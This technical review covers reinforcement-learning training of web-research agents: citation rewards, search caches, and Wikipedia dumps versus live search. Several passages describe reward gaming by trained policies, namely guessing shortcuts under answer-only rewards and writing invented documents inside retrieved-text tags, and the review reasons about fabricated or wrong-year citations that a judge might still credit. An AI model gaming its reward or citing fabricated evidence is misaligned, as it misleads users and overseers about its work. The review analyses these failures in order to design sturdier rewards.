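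Other runs suggest that the citation reward matters most early in training. Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model for 500 steps in three runs, each with a different kind of fixed rubric. The citation reward was on throughout, since such experiments dropped it only after step 650. ScholarQA-CS2 scores rose by 7.2 points with a single general rubric for all questions, 9.8 with rubrics from a language model without search, and 9.4 with rubrics that drew on search results. On the other three benchmarks, eight of the nine scores fell. Even a crude rubric was enough for a large gain on the one benchmark that scores citation support directly. The citation reward is a likely cause, but the format and search rewards were also the same in all three runs, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

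The evidence is consistent with the citation reward teaching the policy to cite fairly quickly, adding little to overall quality after that, and becoming useful again if citations deteriorate. A direct test would be to train a model from the start without the reward and compare citation scores. A rougher check is possible with the published models, since rl-research's model card, *DR Tulu 8B*, lists versions from steps 1,000, 1,900 and 4,000 as available. At step 1,900 the policy had gone 1,250 steps without the reward, while the final version had just trained with it for 650 steps. Scoring both on citations alone would show whether their accuracy differed.

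These results also affect the case for freezing the web, because scoring citations needs no outside service if the snippets are stored and the judge runs locally. DR Tulu used its citation reward in only 1,300 of 4,000 steps, and the judge needed no web access in any of them. When Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, which can run locally, for judging and writing rubrics, the ScholarQA-CS2 score after 1,000 steps was 85.3 instead of 85.8. The remaining cost and instability come from the policy's searches, which continue at every step whether or not the citation reward is on.

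### Broken searches and a different page reader

DR Tulu's search tool also failed at times during training. Around step 1,000 the developers ran out of Serper credits, and every Google search returned an error until they bought more. Reward and rollout length fell, and the number of tool calls rose as the policy retried its searches. Yet the model was clearly better at step 1,900 than at step 1,000. Similar problems with credits and servers occurred several times, and performance generally kept improving.

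The outage probably did so little harm for two reasons. It affected all the rollouts of a question at once, and GRPO cancels a drop in reward that every report shares. The policy could also still search academic papers, which didn't depend on Serper. The citation reward was off at the time, so although the outage didn't derail training on rubrics, the incident doesn't show how a policy learns to cite when its searches fail. Nobody ran a parallel version with working tools to measure how much harm the outage did.

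DR Tulu trained with the page reader Crawl4AI, but its main evaluations used Jina, which extracts text from pages differently. In a planned test of the two readers, the final model averaged 66.0 over the four benchmarks with Crawl4AI and 65.5 with Jina, and no single benchmark differed by more than one point. A team can therefore train with Crawl4AI, the cheaper reader, without losing much report quality.

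Switching page readers is a mild form of transfer, because both readers open live pages and the search engine stays the same. Moving from a frozen collection to the live web is a much larger change. The switch is also weak evidence about citations to web pages. On ScholarQA-CS2, where the score includes citations, the agent rarely needs a page reader. On DeepResearchBench, a set of general research questions, web searches and page visits make up about 55% of the agent's tool use, but the reported score covers comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, not citations.

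### Checking a chain of evidence

The January 2026 paper *Chaining the Evidence* uses the same basic arrangement for a different task. Its agents answer puzzle-like questions that have one short answer but require many linked facts. They search through Serper and open pages through Jina, which returns the first 10,000 characters. They cite URLs instead of snippet IDs. To score an answer, a program extracts up to 20 cited URLs and collects all the search snippets, page text and keyword-matched passages the agent saw from those pages during the rollout. The judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, reads this record instead of visiting the pages.

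The judge looks for different things, though. Before training, a language model splits each question into simple statements about unnamed entities, such as "E4 educated a male activist E6". A statement counts towards the reward if it passes three checks:

- The answer names all the entities in the statement.
- The cited text fully supports the statement with those names filled in.
- Other supported statements link it to the final answer.

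The reward, called a citation-aware rubric reward (CaRR), is the share of statements that pass. The third check stops the agent from getting credit for facts that fit one part of the question but are unrelated to its answer.

CaRR is stricter than DR Tulu's reward about completeness, because the agent has to document every link in the chain, but looser about where citations go. The judge pools the text of all cited pages, so a statement can pass even if the agent attached its source to the wrong sentence. The judge also checks only the statements that come from the question, so the reward doesn't change if the agent adds an unsupported remark. DR Tulu's method would catch both errors, and it also works for open-ended reports, which have no fixed list of facts.

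The training method, C-GRPO, combines CaRR with a reward O for the final answer, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise:

R = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × O × C

C is the rollout's CaRR score divided by the highest in its group. A correct answer with the highest score gets a reward of 1, a correct answer with half that score gets 0.85, and a wrong answer gets 0, however good its citations. When the 4B model was also rewarded for evidence in wrong answers, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search questions, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, below the 14.7% it reached with no citation reward.

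With C-GRPO, both the 4B and the 30B model became more accurate than with a reward for correct answers alone. At the 64,000-token context limit used in training, the average gain across four benchmarks was 5.1 points for the 4B model and 2.6 for the 30B. At twice that limit, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0. The reward for correct answers alone seems to have encouraged shortcuts, as agents trained on it made fewer tool calls as training went on and often guessed from the last few clues in a question.

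The effect on the evidence is visible in a set of BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the 30B model could handle within the training limit:

| Training of the 30B model | Pages cited | Statements with all entities named | Statements with support | Statements linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Plus reward for correct answers | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
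| Plus C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Each question contained 10.1 statements on average. Rewarding only correct answers made the evidence worse than before reinforcement learning, while C-GRPO made it somewhat better. The decline under the first reward accounts for 0.9 of the gap of 1.3 between the two runs in supported statements, and 0.5 of the gap of 1.2 in statements linked to the answer. C-GRPO rewarded what the table measures, so some improvement was to be expected.

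These gains seem to conflict with DR Tulu's experiment, in which dropping the citation reward made no difference. One explanation is that DR Tulu's policy was still trained with detailed rubrics for each question, whereas the comparison model in *Chaining the Evidence* was rewarded only for getting the answer right. CaRR also rewards completeness and citations together. Removing either the check for named entities or the check for links to the answer lowered accuracy, but no experiment removed only the check against cited text. Part of the gain may therefore come from having to work through every clue, with or without a citation.

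A person reviewed the judge's decisions on 164 statements and agreed with 95.1% of them. The statements came from ten rollouts of the 30B model before reinforcement learning, when it could not yet have learned which weak evidence the judge would accept.

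## Caches of search results and pages during training

DR Tulu's stored snippets keep what the judge reads constant, but the policy still searches the live web. A fetch cache reduces that traffic. For each request, the tool server builds a key, which is text that identifies the request, and looks it up in a database. The request is a hit if the database has an entry for that key and a miss otherwise.

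Developers who cache search results and pages during training have to decide which requests count as the same, how widely rollouts share an entry, what happens on a miss, when entries expire and whether to store failed fetches. Between September 2025 and November 2026, five research groups described agents trained with such caches. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-only agent. The other four papers describe agents that also work with images: *MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026), *WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *ModalSearcher* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), whose training method is called SVRL.

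| System | Which requests match | Which rollouts share an entry | On a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoAgent, Zhang and colleagues | Repeats of an earlier request | All, but mostly those of one question | Live search |
| MTA-Agent, Peng and colleagues | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | All | The tool returns an error |
| WeAgent-MMSearch, Liu and colleagues | Identical after normalization | All | Live search |
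| SVRL, Sathish and colleagues | Identical, or Jaccard similarity above 0.85 | All | Live search |
| ModalSearcher, Yin and colleagues | Repeats of an earlier tool call | Those of one question in one training step | Live search |

All five systems reward correct answers, some with adjustments for format or search behaviour, but none rewards citations. SVRL comes closest, because its score also depends on whether the agent correctly marks which retrieved summaries contain evidence for the answer. This section's conclusions about citation rewards are therefore inferences from how the caches work.

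Liu and colleagues measured citations of images. On 150 test questions, their agent cited a retrieved image in 14% of its answers before reinforcement learning and in 21% afterwards. Among the answers that cited an image, the share citing the intended one rose from 48% to 87%. So citations can improve without a separate reward for them, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cache.

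### Which requests count as the same

WeAgent-MMSearch has the strictest rule for reusing cached responses. The server converts each search request to a standard form and returns a stored response only if that form is identical to the stored request's.

Even an exact match can be wrong if the agent's earlier actions affect the result. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache for agents that use a terminal, query databases or analyse videos. In the paper's example, an agent reads a file, changes it and reads it again. A cache that compared only commands would return the old text, because the two read commands are identical. TVCACHE's key therefore includes all the agent's earlier tool calls, in order, except those that the developers have marked as harmless. A web search doesn't change the web, so the query alone is enough for most research agents. An agent that logs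 in or fills out forms would need the longer key.

MTA-Agent's cache key combines the search query or page URL with the question the agent is working on, because the cache stores summaries tailored to that question. InfoAgent's search tool also returns summaries. GPT-4o-mini summarizes each page in up to 60 words, focusing on the query.

Summaries create a problem for a citation reward because an agent that faithfully repeats a summary's error has support in the retrieved text but not in the page itself. A cache returns the same error on every later hit, whereas without one the next rollout would get a new summary, which might be correct.

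### Near matches and the wrong year

SVRL's cache first looks for an identical query. If there is none, it accepts a similar one, using the Jaccard similarity. For two sets A and B, this is the number of elements they share divided by the number of different elements they contain together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an earlier rollout searched for "total number of passengers carried by the city tram network in year 2023", and the policy now sends the same query for 2024. Suppose too that the program compares words, though it could compare characters or other fragments. Each query has 13 different words. The two queries share 12 words and contain 14 different words in total, so their similarity is 12/14, or 0.857. This is above the threshold of 0.85, so the server returns the 2023 results for the 2024 query.

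SVRL's own reward requires the right answer, so it would probably penalize the policy even though its query was good. A citation reward could instead reward the policy for using a figure from the wrong year. If the policy reports the 2023 figure as a 2023 figure, the retrieved text supports it and the citation earns full marks, although the question was about 2024. If the text gives 39 million passengers without naming the year, the policy may present that as the total for 2024, and the judge, which reads the same text, may well accept the claim. Limiting near matches to searches for the same question wouldn't prevent this, because a report about a trend needs figures for several years.

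If one word changes in a query of n different words, the similarity is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which exceeds 0.85 only when n is 13 or more. The risk is therefore greatest for long, specific queries, where a single word can matter most.

MTA-Agent uses a looser threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.75. Cosine similarity compares two texts as lists of numbers. If those numbers were word counts, changing one word in a query of n different words would give a similarity of (n − 1)/n, so any query of five or more words would still pass. Systems of this kind more often use neural network embeddings, which represent meaning. The exact limit would then differ, but two queries that differ only in the year would usually still get similar numbers. If the cache key includes the question as well as the query, false matches become more likely, because two quite different queries for the same long question will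 look alike.

*SemanticALLI* (2026), which studies caching for data-analysis agents, suggests stricter matching thresholds for queries about high-stakes figures. A simple safeguard for citation training would be to reject any near match in which a number, date or name differs from the query.

### How widely rollouts share an entry

ModalSearcher shares cached search results only among the rollouts of one question in one training step. This is the narrowest useful scope, because GRPO and the similar algorithm that Yin and colleagues use compare only those rollouts with each other. When two of these rollouts send the same query, they get the same results, so the difference between their citation scores depends less on luck. Yin and colleagues report that the cache made web search somewhat more stable and training cheaper.

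Sharing also reduces the number of fetches that can fail because of a network fault. Suppose eight rollouts open the same page and each fetch has a 5% chance of failing. Without a cache, the chance that at least one rollout misses the page is 34%. If the rollouts open the page one after another and the server stores the first successful copy, the main remaining risk is the 5% chance that the first fetch fails.

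A cache helps more when queries repeat more often. InfoAgent keeps the intermediate results of every request in Redis, a fast database. Zhang and colleagues found that rollouts of the same question often share most of their queries, so the hit rate is usually high, but they don't give a figure for it.

Kumar and colleagues measured hit rates for a cache that all rollouts of a task shared and that persisted throughout training. The rate rose from 27% to 57% over ten passes through the tasks for database queries, and from 34% to 74% over five passes for questions about videos. On terminal tasks it reached only 32%. Rewards developed almost identically with and without the cache, as expected, because a hit returned the same output as running the tool. With web search, a hit may return different results from a live search, because the live results may have changed since the server stored them.

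The savings from a cache can be small. A typical SVRL run has 400 steps, with 32 questions per step and four rollouts per question, or 51,200 rollouts in total. Sathish and colleagues estimate that such a run makes 10,000 to 25,000 text searches, fewer than one for every two rollouts, and that the cache saves up to 40%. At Brave's price of $5 per 1,000 searches, 25,000 searches would cost $125, and the cache would save at most $50. For a run the size of DR Tulu's, with an estimated search bill of $20,000, a 40% saving would be $8,000.

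Rollouts that share a cache entry can still see different evidence. SVRL's search tool typically summarizes up to six pages, then shows the agent a random selection of two to six summaries. Sathish and colleagues vary the number because a fixed one can lead the agent to overfit to a narrow pattern of evidence. If six summaries are available and each number from two to six is equally likely, any one summary appears two thirds of the time. When two rollouts send the same query, there is a 44% chance that only one of them sees the summary with the crucial figure. This may help train an agent to cope with incomplete evidence, but it brings back some of the luck that the cache removed from the comparison between rollouts.

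### When there is no stored result

When a request isn't in the cache, InfoAgent sends it to live search, which lets the agent try new queries but makes it wait for results. A training step can't finish until its slowest rollout does, so one long rollout with many misses can delay the whole step. Zhang and colleagues therefore try fast paid search services first for each request, up to a low rate limit. These services handle about 15% of requests, and the team's own slower tool handles the rest.

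MTA-Agent can also train without live tool calls. Peng and colleagues saved tool responses while creating their training questions and during earlier training runs. In the replay experiment, the server finds the most similar stored request and returns its saved response, or returns an error if no stored request exceeds the similarity threshold.

Returning errors for queries that aren't in the cache pushes the policy towards old queries. Suppose four rollouts of one question are scored with a citation reward. Two use wording close to a stored query, find a good page and score 0.8. The other two use new wording, get errors, write partly from memory and score 0.4. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update makes the old wording more likely, even if the new queries would have found better pages on the live web. MTA-Agent also ends the search after two failed tool calls in a row, so trying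 two new queries in succession can cut the research short.

Near matches also weaken the learning signal. If a vague query and a precise one retrieve the same stored response, the precise one gets no extra reward. Training then does little to improve the policy's wording, although the two queries could lead to very different pages on the live web.

Peng and colleagues' 8B model averaged 36.6% on six benchmarks before training, 46.3% after training on stored responses and 48.7% after training with live tools. Replaying stored responses therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement from live training. Replay trailed live training by 5.6 points on the team's own test set and by 3.9 on HR-MMSearch, but was 0.9 points better on MMSearch-Plus. The model trained on replay may have learned to search less freely, but missing information in the store or ordinary variation between training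 runs could also explain the pattern. The scores cover only answers. Replay was also not entirely free, since the stored responses came from live calls that the team had already made.

### Expiry and failed fetches

A cache that never expires gradually goes out of date. DR Tulu reports that Google's results change noticeably within a week, so an entry kept for a month of training may differ considerably from what live search would return. MTA-Agent still keeps the first valid response for each key, while WeAgent-MMSearch refreshes its cache periodically so that it doesn't become a fixed offline corpus.

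If the cache were refreshed while a group was running, some rollouts would get the old results and others the new ones. Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving the machines that run the rollouts a stable copy of the cache. But if two rollouts in the same step send a query that is missing from the copy, apparently both go to the live web and may get different results. ModalSearcher shares new results within the group but doesn't keep them for later steps. A system could combine the two approaches by adding a temporary cache for each group to a stable copy for the whole run.

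WeAgent-MMSearch and MTA-Agent store only successful responses, so a fetch that times out can be retried later. If the servers stored errors permanently, a one-minute outage would make a site unavailable for the rest of the run. Storing errors does help within a single group, because every rollout that requests the page then gets the same error, and GRPO cancels a loss of reward that all rollouts share. A reasonable compromise would be to keep an error until the group has finished and then delete it.

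Failures are also hard to recognize. MTA-Agent's filter rejects responses that have fewer than 10 characters or contain phrases such as "timeout" or "rate limit exceeded". A cookie notice or a bot check could pass this filter, and it would then stay in the store, which keeps the first valid response. Sathish and colleagues found cookie and login notices among their retrieved pages.

When a failure can't be repaired, developers still have to decide how to score the rollout. ModalSearcher gives a reward of 0 when unstable tools cause the failure, less than the 0.1 it gives when a rollout ends because the agent made repeated errors. WeAgent-MMSearch instead tries to rescue a failed rollout and, if that doesn't work, excludes it from both the group average and the update. Rescue and exclusion together raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 51.1% to 56.0%. Many of the failures involved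 overlong output or exhausted budgets, so only part of the gain can come from better handling of network faults. For a citation reward, exclusion seems safer, because a zero would count against every citation in the report, including the good ones.

### Rescoring and reruns

A cache can also serve as a record of the evidence. If a team finds a flaw in its judge, it can rescore old reports with a better one, using the text that the policy originally saw. DR Tulu's citation store makes this possible for individual rollouts. A shared cache allows it only if refreshing a page keeps the old version, because otherwise the judge would check the report against text that the policy never saw. Each report would also need to record which version it used. WeAgent-MMSearch partly supports this by storing the origin of each response with its content.

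Repeating the training is much harder. A new policy writes new queries, and even the same policy's wording is partly random. Suppose each rollout makes four searches, and each search has the same independent chance of a hit. With a hit rate of 57%, the highest that Kumar and colleagues measured on database queries, only 11% of rollouts would run entirely from the cache. Even at 90%, about a third would go to the live web at least once. One changed result can alter the next query, which makes another miss more likely.

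The cache therefore can't give a second policy the same environment as the first. If a team changes its citation reward and trains again, the new model may differ because of the reward or because the web has changed since the first run. Refusing queries that aren't in the cache would remove the second cause, but it would favour whichever policy writes queries most like the cached ones. A local search engine over a fixed corpus avoids this dilemma because it can return results for new queries.

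## Search-R1 and training on a Wikipedia dump, compared with training on live search

Several groups have used a copy of Wikipedia as the fixed corpus, which a policy can search free of charge and without rate limits. The agents in this section earned rewards for correct answers, not for citations. The experiments that compare Wikipedia with live search also score only answers, so any lessons these results offer for a citation reward are inferences.

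### The Search-R1 recipe

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to search a 2018 dump (a downloadable copy) of English Wikipedia. The standard preparation of that dump comes from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). It keeps the running text of each article, splits it into separate 100-word blocks and puts the article's title in front of each block, which gives 21,015,324 passages.

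The search engine uses E5, a neural network, to compare the meaning of the query with that of each passage, and returns the three best matches. The policy can then search again or answer, taking at most four actions in total.

The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer word for word and 0 otherwise. One test question asked for the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious. The agent searched for the perfume and found Britney Spears, searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi, and then looked up the town before answering. A model trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The agent would have received the same reward if it had remembered McComb and never searched.

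The text of a rollout mixes words that the policy wrote with passages that the search engine supplied. Ordinary training would adjust the probability of both. Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved text from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In simplified form, the training objective for one rollout is

objective = Σ I(t) × c(t) / Σ I(t)

where c(t) is the usual contribution of token t (the advantage times the limited probability ratio), and I(t) is 1 for a token from the policy and 0 for a retrieved one. Without the mask, a successful rollout would also make the policy more likely to write Wikipedia passages itself. Masking raised the 7B model's average accuracy on seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%, and the 3B model's from 26.2% to 30.3%.

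The 7B model scored 43.1%, compared with 30.4% for a model that received retrieved passages once, without training, and 27.6% for one trained by reinforcement learning without search. So the policy learned something about searching from a reward based only on the answer.

A Search-R1 run had 500 steps of 512 rollouts, or 256,000 rollouts with at most four searches each. Live search through Brave, at $5 per 1,000 requests, would have cost up to about $5,100 per run, and Jin and colleagues report more than a dozen runs. The fixed corpus also made those runs comparable. When they trained one model with the mask and one without, changes in the web could not have caused the difference in results.

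Using a fixed corpus did not by itself make training stable, though. In long runs, the reward collapsed with GRPO but held steady with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. The 7B base model averaged 35.0% with GRPO and 43.1% with PPO. The search engine never changed during these runs, so a similar collapse in training on the live web is not necessarily caused by the search service.

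### R1-Searcher and Tongyi DeepResearch

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a 2019 copy of Wikipedia with 29 million passages and split the training into two stages. For the first 350 questions, the model earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for the right format, whatever its answer. After that, the reward measured how many words the answer shared with the reference, with 2 points deducted for a format error. Without the first stage, one of the two models, Llama, stopped searching and answered everything from memory.

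The format rules also had to stop some rollouts from skipping the search and writing invented documents between the tags that mark retrieved text. With a citation reward, the policy could use this trick to write a passage that supports its claim and then cite it, if the judge took its evidence from the transcript. A store that only the search tool can fill, like DR Tulu's, prevents this.

The Tongyi team used its offline Wikipedia environment only for experiments before the final training on live tools. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, limits on requests per second had slowed development and made early experiments unreliable. The team generated difficult questions specifically for the offline environment, and the reward was again 1 or 0 for the answer.

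Any frozen corpus will lack the answers to some questions, but writing the training questions to fit the corpus solves this problem. If no passage contains the answer, careful research earns no reward, and GRPO can reinforce only lucky guesses. Search-R1 largely avoided this because its training questions came from two datasets built around Wikipedia. A citation reward would also need questions that the corpus can answer, since a policy can't cite support that the corpus doesn't contain.

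### Earlier rewards for citing fixed texts

Researchers were training models to cite sources before Search-R1. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT searched the live web and saved quotations, which people could see when they compared its answers. In 2022, DeepMind used human preferences to train GopherCite to support its answers with word-for-word quotes from documents. The 2023 ALCE benchmark replaced human checks with a model that tests whether passages from fixed collections, including Wikipedia, support each sentence. Huang, Wu and colleagues used such checks as rewards in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), but their model was given its passages and did not search for them. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher trained models to search but rewarded only the answer.

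### What a citation into a dump can point to

Search-R1 shows the policy each passage with its search rank and article title, which is too little information for a citation. In the perfume example, each of the three searches returned a different "Doc 1", so the rank alone doesn't identify a passage.

One solution is to give every passage in the dump a permanent number, so that the judge can look up offline the exact 100 words that the policy read. But the number is useless to a reader and works only with one particular processed file. *Dense Passage Retrieval* had to drop some questions because their source passages came from a different Wikipedia version or had been processed differently, and so didn't match any passage in the collection.

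The other solution is to cite a dated revision of the article. Wikipedia keeps old revisions at permanent addresses, so a team that stores the revision number with each passage can link to the article as it stood when the dump was made. A reader who follows the link sees the text that the agent saw, along with the tables and context that processing removed. If the retrieved text supports a claim, the linked page will almost always support it too, which is rare on the rest of the web. The main exception is articles that Wikipedia has since deleted, because their old revisions are no longer public.

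A claim with a permanent link can still be out of date. The passage about McComb that Search-R1 retrieved gives a population of 12,790, from the 2010 census. If a report cited that passage for the town's current population, the link would open and show the same number, so a judge would have to notice the census year to object.

The 100-word blocks cause a smaller problem because they can split a sentence. One retrieved passage about the singer Gary Barlow starts mid-list with the word "hits", so the number of hits must be in the previous passage. If the policy has read both passages but cites only the second, the judge will find no support for the number, although the article contains it. Citing the article's revision and letting the judge read the whole article would avoid this, but the judge would have more text to read for each check.

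### One model trained both ways

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest comparison of training on Wikipedia with training on live search in *ProMMSearchAgent*. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on 6,549 questions about news pictures. One copy searched a 2025 Wikipedia dump with E5, and the other searched Google through Serper. The training was otherwise identical, with one pass through the questions. The copy trained on Wikipedia averaged 48.8% on five benchmarks, 1.88 points less than the copy trained on live search.

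The reported speedup from local training was also 13.1 times, but this counts only the time spent on tool calls. Those took 457 seconds with the local engine and 6,018 with the live one. The whole run would speed up by less because it also includes generating rollouts and updating the model's weights. Live searches cost $0.50 per 1,000, and local ones cost almost nothing.

Because only the text search differed, the gap can't come from the model, the data or the reward. But it rests on one training run each, and several other changes had larger effects:

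- Yan and colleagues' final agent trained on Wikipedia for two passes through the questions instead of one, and averaged about 53%. The second pass therefore added about 4 points.
- A modest change to the weights in the reward lowered the final agent's average by 3.3 points.
- One of the five benchmarks has only 171 questions but counts for a fifth of the average, so 16 of its questions could account for the entire gap.

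A gap of 1.88 points is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs, but a gap this small makes a very large loss from local training unlikely, at least for questions of this kind.

That is a little surprising, because Wikipedia can't answer many questions about recent news. Yan and colleagues attribute it to their reward. Before training, they let the model try each question eight times without tools, and if it failed every time, they marked the question as needing a search. The reward gave 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.2 for searching when the question needed it (or not searching when it didn't) and 0.1 for the format. If a question needs a search but Wikipedia lacks the answer, a rollout that searches still earns 0.3, while one that guesses wrongly without searching earns 0.1, so the policy can learn to search even when searching finds nothing.

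Their own test of this explanation gives it little support. When they removed the reward for the decision to search, the agent began to search for almost every question, but its average accuracy on the live web fell only from 52.8% to 52.6%.

Yan and colleagues also took 246 questions for which the agent had run a text search, and sent the same queries to Google and the Wikipedia search engine. The agent answered 64.1% correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with Wikipedia's. They take this as proof that the agent learned a way of searching that suits any engine. The queries clearly work on Google, but mediocre queries could also have done better there, because Google covers far more text. A stronger test would have compared these queries with those from the copy trained on Google.

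The result fits the other controlled comparison, the MTA-Agent replay experiment, in which the model trained on stored responses scored 2.4 points lower than the one trained with live tools. Both experiments held the model, questions and reward constant, and both found a drop of about two points.

### Comparisons of released agents

By contrast, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, concluded that agents trained on static or simulated data consistently do worse than agents trained on the live web. They tested published 7B agents on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, with four attempts at each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the benchmarks and on the whole test set. GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam are the hardest of the four.

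| Agent | Search in training | Bamboogle | HotpotQA | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | Wikipedia | 62.4 | 62.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 40.8 |
| Search-R1 | Wikipedia | 75.3 | 72.8 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepResearcher | Live | 78.3 | 79.8 | 20.6 | 10.2 | 56.6 |
| ASearcher | Live | 74.4 | 84.8 | 16.9 | 11.4 | 57.6 |
| Wan and colleagues' base agent | Live | 84.3 | 80.3 | 26.2 | 9.6 | 61.4 |
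| WebSailor | Live | 86.8 | 92.8 | 34.0 | 12.8 | 66.8 |
| Wan and colleagues' best agent | Live | 92.8 | 92.0 | 49.2 | 17.6 | 71.1 |

The overall scores line up with the search environment, but these are finished systems from different teams, and they differ in much more than where they searched. R1-Searcher and Search-R1 are 10 points apart even though both trained on Wikipedia. Wan and colleagues' two agents both trained on the live web, and the gap of about 10 points between them came from a better reward, a different training algorithm, cleaner questions and more tolerance for errors during the test. Search-R1 trails DeepResearcher by 5.8 points and ASearcher by 6.7, so either gap could easily come from such choices. Search-R1 also scored higher than ASearcher on Bamboogle and GAIA, and higher than DeepResearcher on Humanity's Last Exam.

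The choice of reward can affect accuracy more than the choice between a Wikipedia dump and live search. Search-R1 rewarded only exact matches with the correct answer, whereas DeepResearcher gave credit for words shared with it. Song and colleagues tried both kinds of reward on one model with the same Wikipedia corpus. Average accuracy was 39.7% with the exact-match reward and 60.6% with the shared-word reward. Their exact-match reward gave −1 for a wrong answer instead of 0, so the effect in Search-R1 may have been smaller.

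The agents also trained with different tools. ASearcher, DeepResearcher and Wan and colleagues' agents could open web pages during training, while Search-R1 and R1-Searcher received only short passages. DeepResearcher started from a version of the model that could already follow instructions, and the others in the appendix's comparison started from the raw version. Training length differed too, but the better agent did not always train for longer. DeepResearcher trained for only 34 steps, compared with 320 for Wan and colleagues' base agent.

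One result suggests that the test may have put some agents at a disadvantage. ZeroSearch, which trained on search results written by a language model, scored 31.4% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. In Search-R1's experiments, an untrained 7B model answered 40.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly without search, under stricter scoring. The two tests used different samples of questions, but training should not make an agent less accurate than an untrained model. An unfamiliar prompt or search result format could explain the low score, and would probably also lower the scores of other agents trained without the live web.

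*DeepResearcher* (2025) reports significant improvements over agents trained by reinforcement learning on local retrieval, despite the rate limits and blocked pages that its developers had to work around. But DeepResearcher also differs from Search-R1 in its starting model, reward and tools, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of live training either. The same is true of ASearcher. According to Wan and colleagues, its developers tested it both offline and on the live web, but those tests can't show how it would have performed if it had been trained in the other environment.

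The more interesting evidence in *DeepResearcher* is that the trained agent checked answers against several sources and admitted when it could not find an answer. Both habits would help an agent cite well, but training on Wikipedia gives it less practice at the first. Wikipedia usually has one article on a topic, written in a uniform style, so the agent seldom has to choose between a good source and a poor one. A reader who checks citations might notice the effect of having less practice, even though it would hardly change scores on short-answer benchmarks.

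*LiteResearcher* (2026) argues for the opposite approach. It identifies the real web's noise and instability as the main bottleneck in training, and proposes a local world that copies the web's structure. This is compatible with a two-point loss from local training, because a local engine could serve thirteen passes through the questions in the time live search needs for one. The experiment with equal training lengths therefore favours live search, and a comparison with equal budgets might well favour the local corpus.

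### How the training engine shapes searching

The quality of the search engine seems to matter at least as much as whether it is live. To test the effect of quality, some of Search-R1's developers (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 7B model on the same Wikipedia dump with four engines in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. One engine returned random passages, one used BM25, a classic word-matching method, and two used E5, one with fast approximate search and the other with exact search. Retrieval recall measures how well an engine finds relevant text.

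| Engine in training and testing | Retrieval recall | Correct answers | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0% | 24.1% | To avoid searching |
| BM25 | 17.6% | 35.2% | To search more and more often |
| E5, approximate | 26.1% | 37.9% | To search a moderate number of times |
| E5, exact | 30.4% | 43.0% | To search a moderate number of times |

The reward did not depend on the number of searches, so the policy adapted its searching to the quality of the engine's results. It learned to rely on memory when results were useless, and to keep trying new queries when they were poor but occasionally useful. When results were good, it did not need to search repeatedly.

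In the first row, the agent had no useful evidence but still answered 24.1% of the questions correctly, more than half the score of the agent with the best engine. On TriviaQA it reached 49.4%. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent found support for it, so it is risky to infer citation quality from accuracy. If this agent also had to cite sources, it would have nothing relevant to cite for its correct answers.

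A gap in the corpus could have the same effect on a smaller scale. If a Wikipedia dump has good articles on history but little on local transport, the policy may learn that searching helps with history but not with transport. It could then answer transport questions from memory even when it has access to the live web, where a search would have found the operator's page. Jin and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the policy responded to random passages.

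They did test a reward for finding evidence. If the answer was wrong but the format was right, the policy earned an extra 0.1 when its retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, by as much as 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 in the other. *Chaining the Evidence* also found that rewarding evidence in wrong answers reduced accuracy. The test offers little evidence about rewarding citations in correct answers, because the bonus went only to wrong answers and did not require the agent to use the passage it had found.

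Jin and colleagues then took agents trained with BM25 or E5 on Wikipedia and tested them with each of the local engines and with Google. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Engine in training | Bamboogle, same engine | Bamboogle, Google | SimpleQA, same engine | SimpleQA, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.0 | 49.6 | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| E5, approximate | 40.0 | 52.8 | 16.9 | 60.3 |
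| E5, exact | 42.4 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 60.3 |

Every agent improved by 13 to 43 points with Google. The engine used in training made a much smaller difference, at most 6.4 points once all three agents had Google. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scores stayed between 27% and 33% in every combination, presumably because the questions depend more on reasoning than on looking things up. For short answers, a policy trained on an old Wikipedia dump can therefore use a better engine straight away. It's unclear from the scores whether the BM25 agent still searched often, which would make it slower and more expensive on a paid service.

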